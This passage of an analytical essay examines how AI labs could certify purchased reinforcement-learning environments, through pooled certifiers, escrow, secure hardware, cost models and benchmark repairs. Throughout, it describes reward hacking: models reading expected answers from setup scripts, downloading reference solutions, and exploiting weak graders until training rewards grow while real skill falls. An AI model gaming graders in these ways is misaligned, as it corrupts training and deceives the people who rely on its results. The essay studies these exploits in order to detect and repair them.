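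If the labs owned the certifier as well as paying it, that could add another bias. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined the years when two large shareholders together held about 23.5 per cent of Moody's. In those years, Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which those shareholders had important investments. Several environment vendors have investors from the leading labs, so a lab-owned certifier might favour those vendors without being told to.

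A pool would approve several certifiers, draw one at random for each product and pay it a flat fee. Random assignment would prevent labs and vendors from rewarding a certifier with the next contract, and pool members from giving rivals' products to the weakest certifier. A second certifier would repeat one audit in five, adding about a fifth to the total cost. Repeating audits this often would make a bad audit more likely to be discovered and to damage the certifier's reputation.

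A single re-audit is weak evidence, however. If the true rate is 19 per cent and two honest certifiers each test a different random 200 tasks, their results will typically differ by about 4 points. Averaged over 20 re-audits, the difference due to chance shrinks to just under 1 point, so a certifier that regularly reported 3 points too low would stand out. Accuracy pay should therefore depend on a certifier's whole record for the year. The bonus in Gujarat likewise depended on an average over nine pollutants rather than a single reading.

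Random assignment needs at least two or three competent certifiers. If the industry can't support that many, the pool could use one main certifier and a smaller one for the re-audits. Both certifiers apply the same standard, so re-audits don't expose weaknesses in the standard itself. Members that sell environments, or own shares in companies that do, therefore shouldn't have a vote on it.

This fourth scheme has the best evidence behind it, and it can keep much of the advantage that Stahl and Strausz find in seller certification. That advantage comes from the vendor's decision to seek an inspection, and a vendor can make that decision without choosing the inspector. Vendors could apply to the pool and pay it a fixed fee, and the pool would assign and pay the certifier. Labs would still learn something when a vendor chose not to apply, if they published the list of applicants and were known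 to pay less for products not on it.

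## Software escrow and the problem of inspecting secret goods

A pool of labs can assign and pay a certifier fairly, but the certifier still has to inspect the product. Vendors have good reason to keep it secret, because anyone who has read a task, its grader and its reference solution can write a close copy. Makers of business software have the same worry about their source code. Since the 1980s, many of them have left a copy with a neutral party that releases it to the customer only if certain agreed events occur. This arrangement, called software escrow, gives the customer some security without showing it the code.

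### Why a buyer cannot simply look

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described this problem for information in general. A buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". If the seller shows nothing, Arrow suggests, the buyer may go by the average value of similar information in the past, as labs do in the lemons example. *Conditional Recall* (2025) models Arrow's paradox as a game and concludes, as Akerlof did, that sellers of valuable information then leave the market.

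A vendor can let a lab inspect a random sample, but estimating the share of hackable tasks more precisely requires showing more of the product. Suppose a lab is considering 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each and attacks a sample without finding an exploit. If the sample has 50 tasks, up to about 6 per cent of the product could still be hackable, by the 3/n rule. Lowering that limit to 1.5 per cent takes 200 tasks, so the vendor would have to hand over $200,000 worth of tasks before any sale. The lab could train on them without paying, and the vendor would struggle to prove it. A vendor hoping for an exclusive contract could also lose the higher price that exclusivity brings.

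A public leak is worse because the leaked task loses most of its value for every lab, including those that paid for it. If a task and its solution appear on a website, labs may collect them with other web data, and their models may then recall the answer instead of working it out.

Arrow notes that the paradox would disappear if sellers could enforce property rights in information, but he doubts that any law can fully achieve this. One item of information is hard to distinguish from similar ones, and employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) adds that a non-disclosure agreement helps only after someone has broken it, when the victim has to find evidence and sue. The paper cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many deals never happen because the founder fears imitation.

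A lab can judge a task without reading it, though, if it knows how often the grader accepts wrong answers. A certifier can report that rate without sharing any code.

### How software escrow works

An escrow agreement is between a supplier, a customer and an escrow agent. *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), from Virginia's state technology agency, VITA, includes a model contract. Under this contract, the supplier deposits the source code, a list of the tools needed to build it, and documents that would let a stranger maintain the software. The agent must test each deposit within 30 days. It releases the deposit if the supplier goes bankrupt, stops trading, breaches the contract or neglects its support duties for 60 days. The customer then gets a permanent licence to use the code and share it with another support firm. VITA puts the cost at roughly $1,000 to $2,000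 a year.

The basic service can be very limited. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* explains that the company's staff open every deposit and compare it with the supplier's description. If the description lists three CDs labelled A, B and C, they count the discs and read the labels. Customers who want more can pay for verification, which agents sell in levels. The last column of the table applies each test to a training environment.

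| Test | What the escrow agent does | What it would establish about an environment |
|---|---|---|
| File list | Catalogues the files and checks that they open | The tasks and graders are present |
| Inventory and analysis | Looks for build instructions and outside components | A stranger has what is needed to start it |
| Compile test | Rebuilds the software from the deposit | The environment builds |
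| Binary comparison | Compares the rebuilt files with those the customer runs | The deposit matches the lab's copy |
| Full usability test | Runs the rebuilt software | Tasks start and reference solutions pass |

The lower levels of verification are cheap. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* lists $295 for a file listing and $1,095 for an engineer's analysis of the deposit. Rebuilding used to take a specialist, but Codekeeper's *Software verification* offers AI agents that rebuild a deposit in a sealed laboratory within hours. Codekeeper also sells an "exit exercise", in which its staff recover the software without the vendor's help and test the functions the customer cares about most.

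### How often deposits prove incomplete

Iron Mountain reports that over 76 per cent of the deposits sent to it for analysis were incomplete. It needed more information from the developer to compile 92 per cent of those it examined, and 38 per cent of verified deposits had no build instructions. These figures are undated and come from a company that was selling verification. Customers may also have paid for analysis mainly when they had doubts. A directory entry for Iron Mountain gives the share of incomplete deposits as 80 to 90 per cent and cites unnamed studies, so the exact number deserves little weight.

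The only evidence from a party that doesn't sell verification concerns a different kind of escrow. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, requires the registries that run endings such as .org to deposit their registration records with an agent. In ICANN's *Contractual Compliance New gTLD Registry Audit Report* (2022), the number of domains in escrow differed from the number reported to ICANN at two of 28 registries. With so few registries, the true share with a mismatch could be anywhere from about 1 to 24 per cent. In ICANN's audit of 21 registries (2026), the only escrow problem listed is that two registries paid the agent's fees late.

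Registration records are easier to deposit than source code because they follow a fixed format and don't have to be compiled or built. The contrast with Iron Mountain's figures therefore doesn't prove that audits keep deposits complete. But it suggests that an environment certifier should require a standard format, and OpenEnv's validation command could already check part of such a format.

### What escrow solves and what it leaves open

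Escrow gives a customer access to code it couldn't otherwise see, lets the customer carry on if the supplier fails, and provides a dated record of what the supplier deposited. Continuity matters when a lab buys from a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. But Mezrich's *Source Code Escrow* (2001) observes that releases are rare and questions whether customers need escrow. Environments also age faster than business software. If their complexity has to double every six to eight months, as Halluminate's chief executive says, a 60-day wait for a release takes up a quarter to a third of that period.

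Hosted software is harder to deposit. Iron Mountain warns that a deposit of a cloud service is useless without details of the servers it runs on and the customer's data. If a vendor's grader is another company's commercial AI model, the vendor can't deposit that model at all.

None of the five tests checks whether the software does its job well. An environment whose grader rewards every attempt could pass them all, even the usability test, just as it could pass OpenEnv's validation command. A binary comparison would confirm that the lab had received the same bad grader. The escrow agent's duty is to establish that the deposit is complete, so an environment certifier would also have to attack the grader.

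### An audit modelled on escrow

A certifier could combine the two in one procedure:

1. The vendor uploads the whole environment. The certifier calculates its hash and sends the hash to the lab, which places the purchase price with the certifier. Escrow agents already do something similar, since NCC Group's *Escrow Management Center How to Upload an Electronic Deposit* describes a system that calculates a checksum for every upload.
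2. The certifier rebuilds the environment from the deposit alone, on isolated machines. In Escode's *Independent Build Verification*, a consultant does this for ordinary software and records every fix along the way.
3. The certifier attacks a random sample of tasks on the agreed budget and measures false rejects.
4. The lab receives the error rates and the general kinds of fault, without any task text or working exploits.
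5. If the rates are within limits set in the contract, the certifier releases the code to the lab and the money to the vendor. The lab checks the hash. If the rates are too high, the money goes back and the certifier deletes its working copies.

Fixing the limits beforehand protects the vendor from a lab that reads a good report and then haggles over the price. A vendor could also prepare a special copy for the test, and the hash protects the lab against that.

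Isolation is hard because the strongest attacking models run on the servers of the labs that made them. An attack through Anthropic's or OpenAI's public service would send the text of each task to a possible buyer or a buyer's rival. The certifier could get the lab to promise not to keep the data, or run an openly released model on its own machines. Such a model will often be a weaker attacker, but giving it the grader's code would partly make up for this, as it did for Luna in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues.

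A vendor also wants every copy destroyed after a failed sale, but the certifier needs to keep the exploits in case the vendor disputes the result. The certifier could store them encrypted for a few months, with the key released only if both sides agree or an arbitrator orders it.

### What each party entrusts to the certifier

Vendors trust the certifier with everything they sell. A certifier that holds 20 products worth $500,000 each has $10 million of other companies' secrets on its machines, which makes it an attractive target for theft. Mezrich criticises escrow agents' terms on confidentiality, liability and indemnity. An environment certifier would need much better terms, and a fee of $2,000 a year could hardly pay for the insurance they would require.

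A certifier improves by reusing tricks from earlier audits, but a trick learned on one vendor's product may reveal how that vendor builds its graders. The contract could let the certifier reuse general methods, such as storing expected outputs in a table, but forbid it to reuse tasks or code. This distinction will be hard to enforce, for the reasons Arrow gave about similar items of information and employees who move between firms.

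AI inspectors can be better than human inspectors at forgetting what they have read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace in which AI agents read information for a buyer and lose all memory of it if they don't buy. Allowing inspection improved the quality of buyers' results. A certifier could use models for most of an audit and then wipe their records, so that engineers read only the cases that need human judgement.

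The buying lab has less at stake than the seller, but a rival that saw which products it is considering and what error rates it will accept would learn what it plans to train next. The certifier would also hold the lab's payment. Controlling both the payment and the verdict would make the certifier an easy target for bribes, so a bank or separate escrow agent should hold the money instead.

### The lab's harder secret

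Vendors can place their environments in escrow, but a lab won't deposit its newest model. The certifier would want the model because how easily an environment can be hacked depends on which model is trained in it. It would also want the lab's training method, because small changes in settings can determine when a model starts to cheat. Both are worth far more to the lab than any environment.

The easiest substitute for the lab's model is a public model instructed to cheat, which exposes none of the lab's secrets. Its results set only a minimum, both because the lab's model is stronger and because more attempts may find more exploits. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 per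 cent, and results were still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a figure a lower bound, and a certifier should do the same whenever more attempts keep finding more exploits.

#### Working inside the lab

The certifier could also go to where the model is kept. Escrow has a precedent in Escode's *Standard Build Verification*, in which consultants visit the software's owner and watch it rebuild the software. This keeps the owner's secrets on site, but the owner also prepares the machines used for the test.

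AI labs limit what outside safety evaluators can inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that these evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs, and that even this requires the developer's consent. Access to source code, training data and internal results was very limited in January 2026. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that such limits make evaluations less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but for assessing a model's risks, so an environment certifier probably couldn't rely on it.

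Black-box access would be enough to attack an environment, because the attacker only has to act in it and receive the results. Predicting what training will reinforce requires more information, including the lab's settings and records of earlier runs.

A few evaluators now have that kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They did not have access to the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

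OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research, one of the assessors, will work inside OpenAI for four months with access to unreleased models and relevant training data. One claim they will assess is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. This is close to what an environment certifier would want to examine. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

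Labs can give outsiders access to an unreleased model when they want to. They have done so for a handful of organisations they chose themselves, and under public pressure over safety. That pressure doesn't extend to the quality of the tasks they buy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a company it already ran a joint business group with.

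Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports concern that evaluators embedded at AI labs could take secrets to competitors. This is the labs' main fear, and it is especially hard for a shared certifier to address. Measures under discussion include having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Under the second measure, a certifier that serves five labs would need five separate teams, which would eliminate much of the saving from sharing. Its published results could also give rivals a clue to an unreleased model's ability by showing the share of tasks the model solves.

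#### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that hides the programs and data inside it, even from the machine's owner. In the scheme by Stephenson and colleagues, a seller's AI agent shows an invention to a buyer's AI agent inside such hardware. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. If a reinforcement learning environment is worth $500,000 to a lab and would be worth $300,000 to the vendor without a deal, the scheme's bargaining rule splits the $200,000 difference equally, so the lab pays $400,000.

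The same hardware could in principle hold the vendor's environment, the lab's newest model and the certifier's attack program, and let out only the exploit rate. Stephenson and colleagues calculate how valuable a secret it can protect. They split the secret among several hardware providers so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each colluding provider has a chance p of being found out, and discovery costs a penalty C, the secret is safe up to a value of

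kC × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ

(An earlier step in their derivation doesn't match this final formula, which assumes that the theft comes to light if any one of the k providers is found out.)

With a penalty of $10 million and a 10 per cent chance of detection, one provider can protect a secret worth about $1.1 million, and a scheme that needs three colluders can protect one worth about $11 million. Either arrangement is enough for a typical environment. Protecting a lab's model worth $1 billion under the three-provider scheme would require a penalty of about $900 million, more than most providers could pay. Splitting the secret also suits stored data better than a running model, which normally has to run in one place. Secure hardware therefore looks more useful for protecting the vendor from the certifier than for persuading a lab to send its model out.

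Hardware that releases only a number also prevents people from reviewing the evidence behind it. OpenAI's playbook describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successful runs and removed those that involved reward hacking.

#### Sending the attack to the lab

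A cheaper option is for the certifier to send its attack methods to the lab. After buying a certified environment, the lab would attack it with its own newest model, using the certifier's prompts, list of known tricks and exploit checker. Xiaomi already attacks its training environments internally, so the work would not be new to a large lab. The certifier would see only the exploits the lab reported, which reveal little about how the lab trained its model.

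A lab that finds an exploit might prefer not to report it, especially if rivals have bought the same environment. The vendor could give the lab a reason to report by offering a refund for each confirmed exploit. Before paying, the vendor could run the exploit on its own copy, and the certifier could then reopen the certificate for every other buyer.

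## When one shared check beats many private ones

A lab can always test a purchased environment itself, with its own engineers and newest model, so a certificate has to be better value than in-house testing. A certifier can be better value because it does the work once for every buyer. If k labs buy the same environment and each would otherwise spend C on checking it, one equally good check saves them a total of (k − 1)C. In practice the saving is smaller, because the certifier charges a margin, lacks the labs' newest models and makes buyers wait.

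### The condition for sharing

Let F be the certifier's total fee, which the k labs split equally. Let L be the loss that defective tasks would cause one lab if nobody found them. The lab's own check prevents a share d₁ of that loss, and the certifier's check prevents d₂, which is usually smaller because the certifier has to attack with public models. W is what it costs a lab to wait for the certificate. Each lab gains from sharing if

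C − F/k > (d₁ − d₂)L + W

A lab gains from a shared check when it saves more money on checking than it loses because the check is less accurate and slower.

If only one lab buys the environment, the left side becomes C − F. The certifier has to do the same work as the lab and earn a profit on it, so F is larger than C and there is no saving. Kourabi and Patel write that most start-ups sell under exclusive contracts, which puts much of the market in this position. A single buyer might still want a certifier that is more skilled than its own staff, or one that can inspect code the vendor won't show the buyer before the sale. Some of the saving also remains if a vendor reuses one test runner or feedback program in products for several labs, because the certifier can check that shared code once.

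### What checks and repairs cost

Automated attacks are cheap, at about 30 cents a task in Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, but engineers' time costs far more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and Reflection reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, repaired 391 and retired 89. It reports 404 hours of work by 23 engineers. Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of terminal tasks that Zeng and colleagues attacked, received even more attention per task before its release. Each of its 89 tasks had an average of three hours of human review, according to *every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

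| Work | Reported cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Attack coding tasks and compare the patches (Rajan) | $14.36 for 49 tasks | $0.29 |
| Repair or retire 480 tasks (Dan and colleagues) | 404 hours | 50 minutes |
| The same hours, if they cover only the 200 tasks flagged in the last audit round | 404 hours | 2 hours |
| Review before release (*every benchmark is broken*) | about 267 hours for 89 tasks | 3 hours |

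The whole repair may have taken more than 404 hours. In the paper's summary, that figure covers all 480 tasks, but in its description of the engineers' work, it covers ruling on the 200 tasks that AI audits had flagged in the last round. Engineers had already revised many of the 387 tasks flagged in the round before.

### A purchase of 1,000 tasks

Suppose a vendor sells 1,000 coding tasks and 250 of them are defective. Using the lower estimate of computing costs, $480 per task, the defective ones would waste up to $120,000 at each lab. At the pace of SWE-bench Pro V2, checking all 1,000 would take about 550 hours. With engineers at an assumed $100 an hour and $300 in model fees, the check would cost roughly $56,000.

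In this example, a lab's own check costs $56,000 and prevents 80% of the waste. The defects it misses cost the lab another $24,000, for a total of $80,000. The certifier charges $84,000, one and a half times the cost of the work, to cover insurance, repeat audits and a profit it would not want to lose. The table shows each lab's share of the fee plus its remaining waste, excluding any cost of delay.

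| Labs sharing the check | Certifier finds 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $108,000 | $120,000 | $132,000 | $144,000 |
| 2 | $66,000 | $78,000 | $90,000 | $102,000 |
| 3 | $52,000 | $64,000 | $76,000 | $88,000 |
| 5 | $41,000 | $53,000 | $65,000 | $77,000 |

Certification is cheaper than the lab's own check if it costs the lab less than $80,000 in total. With one buyer, even a certifier that found every defect would be too expensive, since its fee alone is $84,000. If two buyers split the fee, the certifier has to find a little over 68% of the defects, and if five split it, a little over 47%.

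The accuracy of a check matters more when computing is more expensive. At the high estimate of $2,400 per task, the defective tasks put $600,000 at risk, and a lab that runs its own check has a total cost of $176,000. Five labs that share a certifier with a 70% detection rate would each spend $197,000. The certifier now has to find at least 74% of the defects for sharing to cost each lab less than its own check. Labs with long, costly rollouts have more reason to check for themselves.

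Delay can cancel the saving too. If the tasks cost $1,000 each and lose half their value in seven months, one extra week costs a lab over $20,000, most of the $27,000 that each of five labs saves with a 70% detection rate. A vendor can avoid the delay by getting the product certified before offering it for sale.

Nearly all of the $56,000 pays for people. Labs would save almost nothing by sharing the automated attacks, and they would lose the chance to attack with their own newest models. The certifier could sensibly do the work that needs engineers, such as measuring false rejects and settling disputed exploits, while each lab reruns the attacks itself. These reruns raise the detection rate and cost each lab a few hundred dollars, or more if the attackers are agents that work for an hour on each task.

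The formula also leaves out a drawback of replacing k checks with one. A defect that the certifier misses reaches every buyer, whereas labs that check separately miss different defects. If three labs each found 60% of the defects independently and pooled their results, they would find 94%. Competing labs are unlikely to pool results, but a certifier that accepts exploit reports from all its buyers can recover part of the benefit of pooling.

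### Shared repair of public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are the best available evidence on shared checking, because anyone can use a repair that someone else has made. Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, a demanding test, its makers had an adversarial agent try to cheat on every task. Several labs and data vendors called its environments some of the best they had seen.

Within months, Terminal-Bench's public issue trackers held over 50 open reports of defective tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined these reports with records of earlier attempts. AI agents then proposed a diagnosis and a repair for each task, and human maintainers decided what to change. The resulting version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, had flagged only 11 when it audited the benchmark on its own.

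When Buchanan and colleagues retested 19 agents on the repaired benchmark, some scores rose by more than 10 percentage points, though the ranking stayed much the same. An early version of the study, also called *Benchmarks as Software*, found that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts at the changed tasks had gone into work that the repaired benchmark confirmed as solvable. This figure comes from evaluation rather than training, but it suggests that a defective task wastes only part of the computing spent on it.

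If that share held in the example above, the loss per lab would fall from $120,000 to about $35,000, so no lab would spend $56,000 on its own to prevent it. But five labs could still share a certifier with a 70% detection rate and each end up about $7,000 better off than with no check.

The AI agents were useful for sorting tasks but unreliable as judges. Buchanan and colleagues report that the agents' flags had 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall when measured against the final repairs. The agents flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missed eight defective ones. These figures overstate the agents' independent skill, because their flags helped determine which tasks the maintainers repaired.

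Of the 28 tasks, 43% had broken because a software package, website or other outside service changed after release. The cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this fault, so the team relied on rerunning each task's reference solution. A certifier could rerun the solutions every week at little cost.

Version 2.1 still had exploitable tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes the model developers' audit of 500 passing attempts on the repaired benchmark. An AI judge classified 24 of them, across 10 of the 89 tasks, as reward hacking. In eight cases the model had read the expected answer in a setup script, and in four it had downloaded the reference solution from Terminal-Bench's public repository. Making the benchmark public let outsiders repair it but also gave models access to the answers. Rajan separately found four wrong passes on version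 2.0 that version 2.1 would also have accepted.

Terminal-Bench has since adopted an automated audit for exploits. Zeng and colleagues report that its official repository uses an earlier version of their attack-and-repair loop. That version is probably the one in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), which cut the success rate of a stronger model's attacks on Terminal-Bench from 39% to 17% when the attacker had no hints, and from 50% to 39% when it had documented exploits to copy.

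Terminal-Bench's maintainers now treat repair as permanent work. For version 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. When the first part of the version number changes, users need to run the attempts again. When the second changes, they only need to grade the existing attempts again, and when the third changes, the old results stand. An environment certifier could use the same rule to decide how much of an audit to repeat. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI all gave grants for the leaderboard runs, so competing labs will sometimes help pay for a shared test.

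Rajan then attacked 62 tasks of version 4.1 and beat two, both times with the tests visible. In Zeng and colleagues' earlier audit, attackers beat 47 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. The difference is encouraging, but Rajan used fewer attempts, one model instead of three and a stricter definition of a hack, and many of the tasks in version 4.1 are new.

SWE-bench Pro V2 shows how a repair can fix one kind of error and leave the other in place. When a test required something the instruction never mentioned, the engineers added it to the instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new text. Dan and colleagues examined 27 instruction repairs, 18 of them on tasks that every system had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

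The engineers did much less about false accepts. They had a rule against writing new tests, so they discarded 33 tasks with thin tests and repaired only one. This helps explain why Rajan's attacker could still beat 23 of 100 sampled tasks after the repair. On another 35 tasks, the attacker produced a passing patch, but Rajan's scripts couldn't determine whether it was correct, so the true share may be higher.

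Repairs also become outdated as models improve. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the original SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), stronger agents may exploit openings that were harmless when a benchmark came out. A shared check therefore has to be repeated every few months, and k has to be large enough to cover the cost each time.

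### How much harm a leaky grader does

The value of any check depends on L, and the evidence on L conflicts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the most careful test, found almost no harm. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises, and fixed the main analysis in advance. One group of training runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, which accept many wrong programs. The other used about 105 generated tests per task. The groups were otherwise the same, and each had five runs of 400 steps.

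On new problems, the models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the weak tests. The 90% interval runs from −0.42 to +0.74 points, well within the 1.5-point difference that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs flagged as wrongly rewarded and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others were flagged because of faults in the stronger tests.

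The wrong programs seem to have done little damage because training didn't make them more common. They were ordinary mistakes that happened to pass; models made the same errors before training, and wrong programs' share of the rewarded programs stayed flat. Two other model families gave similar bounds. However, all three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the exercises were short, and Zhang makes no claim about longer training or larger models.

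Hacks are more dangerous when training can multiply them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when reward rises while correct answers become rarer. Suppose a grader accepts 50% of a model's answers and a fifth of those are hacks, so 40% of all answers are correct. If acceptance later rises to 60% but two fifths of the accepted answers are now hacks, only 36% of all answers are correct. The reward curve shows a 10-point gain even though the model has become worse. Moya and colleagues also find a feedback loop, in which a larger share of hacks among the rewarded answers pushes the model harder towards hacking.

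The harm may also spread beyond the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whom Rajan cites, linked reward hacking to wider misbehavior. Zeng and colleagues cite a stronger claim from an August 2026 Anthropic post, that hackable environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment. Zhang's result doesn't contradict this, because the wrong programs in that experiment contained no deliberate cheating. Zhang says deliberate cheating is what links reward hacking to wider misbehavior in the earlier research.

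Isolated weak tests probably do a lab little harm, while a trick that works on many tasks can ruin a training run. If so, L can't be judged well from the number of hackable tasks alone. Rajan's audits of training data support this. Attackers can beat a large share of tasks, but when nobody had asked the model to cheat, 5.4% of the answers that graders rewarded in R2E-Gym's data were judged wrong, and 2.3% in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. A certifier should therefore report exploits that work across many tasks separately from single false accepts.

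A shared check could also help buyers see where bad rewards are likely to appear. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. The ranking of tasks by this count closely matched their ranking by how often programs were wrongly rewarded during training (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). A lab could use the count to decide which tasks to repair first, though it doesn't predict how much damage those tasks would do.

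### Audits during training

A lab can also wait for the model to find the flaws and correct the rewards as it trains, but this takes outside information about which answers are correct, for example from an engineer, an independent AI judge or stronger tests. Moya and colleagues prove that the rewards alone aren't enough. Suppose two environments use the same grader, but every answer it accepts is right in the first and some are wrong in the second. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record, and no program given only that record can tell the two environments apart.

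Such information is expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study how to get the most from a limited amount. Their method has three steps:

1. The cheap grader scores every rollout, and the lab sorts the groups of rollouts by how many passed.
2. A stronger check examines every passing rollout in the groups with the fewest passes, then moves up the list until it has used its budget.
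3. A rollout caught hacking gets a reward below that of an ordinary failure. In one of their two settings, a pass earns 3.5, a failed attempt 0.5 and a caught hack −2.5.

The method starts with groups that have few passes because a rare pass has the strongest effect on training. In a group of 16, a passing rollout gets a weight of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, but 0.97 if it is one of eight. The penalty for hacks also matters. If all the passes in a group are hacks and they get the same reward as failures, the group has no effect on the model. A reward of −2.5 instead trains the model away from hacking.

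In the setting with those rewards, Li and colleagues started from a model that already hacked in 24% of rollouts. Auditing a third of the passes in this way brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three repetitions. When they chose the groups at random, with the same penalty and budget rule, the model hacked in 36% to 52% of rollouts near the end, and they used about twice as many audits.

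This method is a strong alternative to certification because it uses the lab's own model and responds to its behavior. But the experiments used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the method depends on the lab already having a stronger, reliable check. A lab that buys an environment often has only the vendor's grader. It also learns about the faults after paying, and every buyer repeats the work.

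A certifier could supply the missing check by writing tests like those Rajan produced for the wrong patches in SWE-smith's data. It could keep a hidden set of these tests for each product and license it to every buyer for use during training. Certification and auditing during training would then support each other, and several labs can share the cost of writing the tests.

### Refunds, bounties and other rivals

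A lab could hold back part of the price until training has finished. This gives the vendor a reason to be careful only if the lab is likely to find the faults. Suppose attacking and repairing a task properly costs the vendor $150. If the lab holds back $200 per task, the vendor saves money by being careful only if the lab has more than a 75% chance of catching a faulty task. If the chance is 30%, the lab would have to hold back more than $500 per task. A vendor with a handful of employees may not be able to wait months for that much of its income. The lab also has a reason to claim faults that don't exist, unless the contract requires it to hand over a working exploit. As with a warranty, the money held back may not cover the cost of the wasted computing.

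Bounties would pay outsiders for each exploit they find and attract many different attackers, which helps uncover unusual exploits. However, a lack of claims doesn't show that an environment is sound, because hunters may have given up early or never looked. A certifier, by contrast, can report how many attempts failed. Hunters also need to see the tasks, so a vendor that sells secret environments would have to give them access through something like an escrow system. The existing bounties in this trade have a different purpose. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) offers from $100 to more than $5,000 for building an open environment. By October 2025 the program had collected over 400 environments but listed only about 80 reviewed implementations, so getting environments built was apparently easier than reviewing them.

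Open audit tools reduce C, the cost of a private check, so labs save less by sharing a check. BenchJack, the tool in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), looks for an exploit, passes it to a coding agent that repairs the benchmark, and then attacks again. Three rounds cut successful hacks to nearly zero on benchmarks that were already well designed. But the same tool guided the repairs and measured the result. If every vendor hardens its graders against the same public tool, a clean result from that tool is weak evidence that the graders will withstand a new attacker, as Opus 5 showed against the graders that Luna had hardened. A certifier would need private attacks that vendors can't practise against.

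Vendors can also sell audits, and they have the skills to do them. Terminal-Bench credits Turing, Bespoke Labs, Scale AI and Snorkel AI, among others, with helping to report, fix and review its tasks. Scale AI created SWE-bench Pro, later led its repair, and published the unflattering result that two thirds of the tasks were repaired or removed. But outsiders had already exposed serious faults before the repair, and an outsider found the remaining false accepts afterward. Vendors have a reason to be harsh when they audit a competitor and to stop early when they audit their own product. Labs can use the exploits that such audits find, but they have less reason to trust a vendor that reports finding none.

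### Laws on AI auditors

Legal rules for auditors could make certificates more credible, but current proposals seem to address other things. California's AB 1405, as considered in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing audits required by state law. It defines an auditor as someone who assesses an AI system or model for another party. A training environment is ordinarily neither a system nor a model in this sense, although a grader that is itself an AI model might qualify. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models duties related to catastrophic risks, so it doesn't regulate the quality of the tasks they buy.

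Neither text appears to require anyone to audit a purchased environment. Even if AB 1405 became law in that form, a firm that certified environments at a lab's request would probably not have to enrol. Labs would have to write the rules on independence, disclosure and liability into their own contracts with the certifier.
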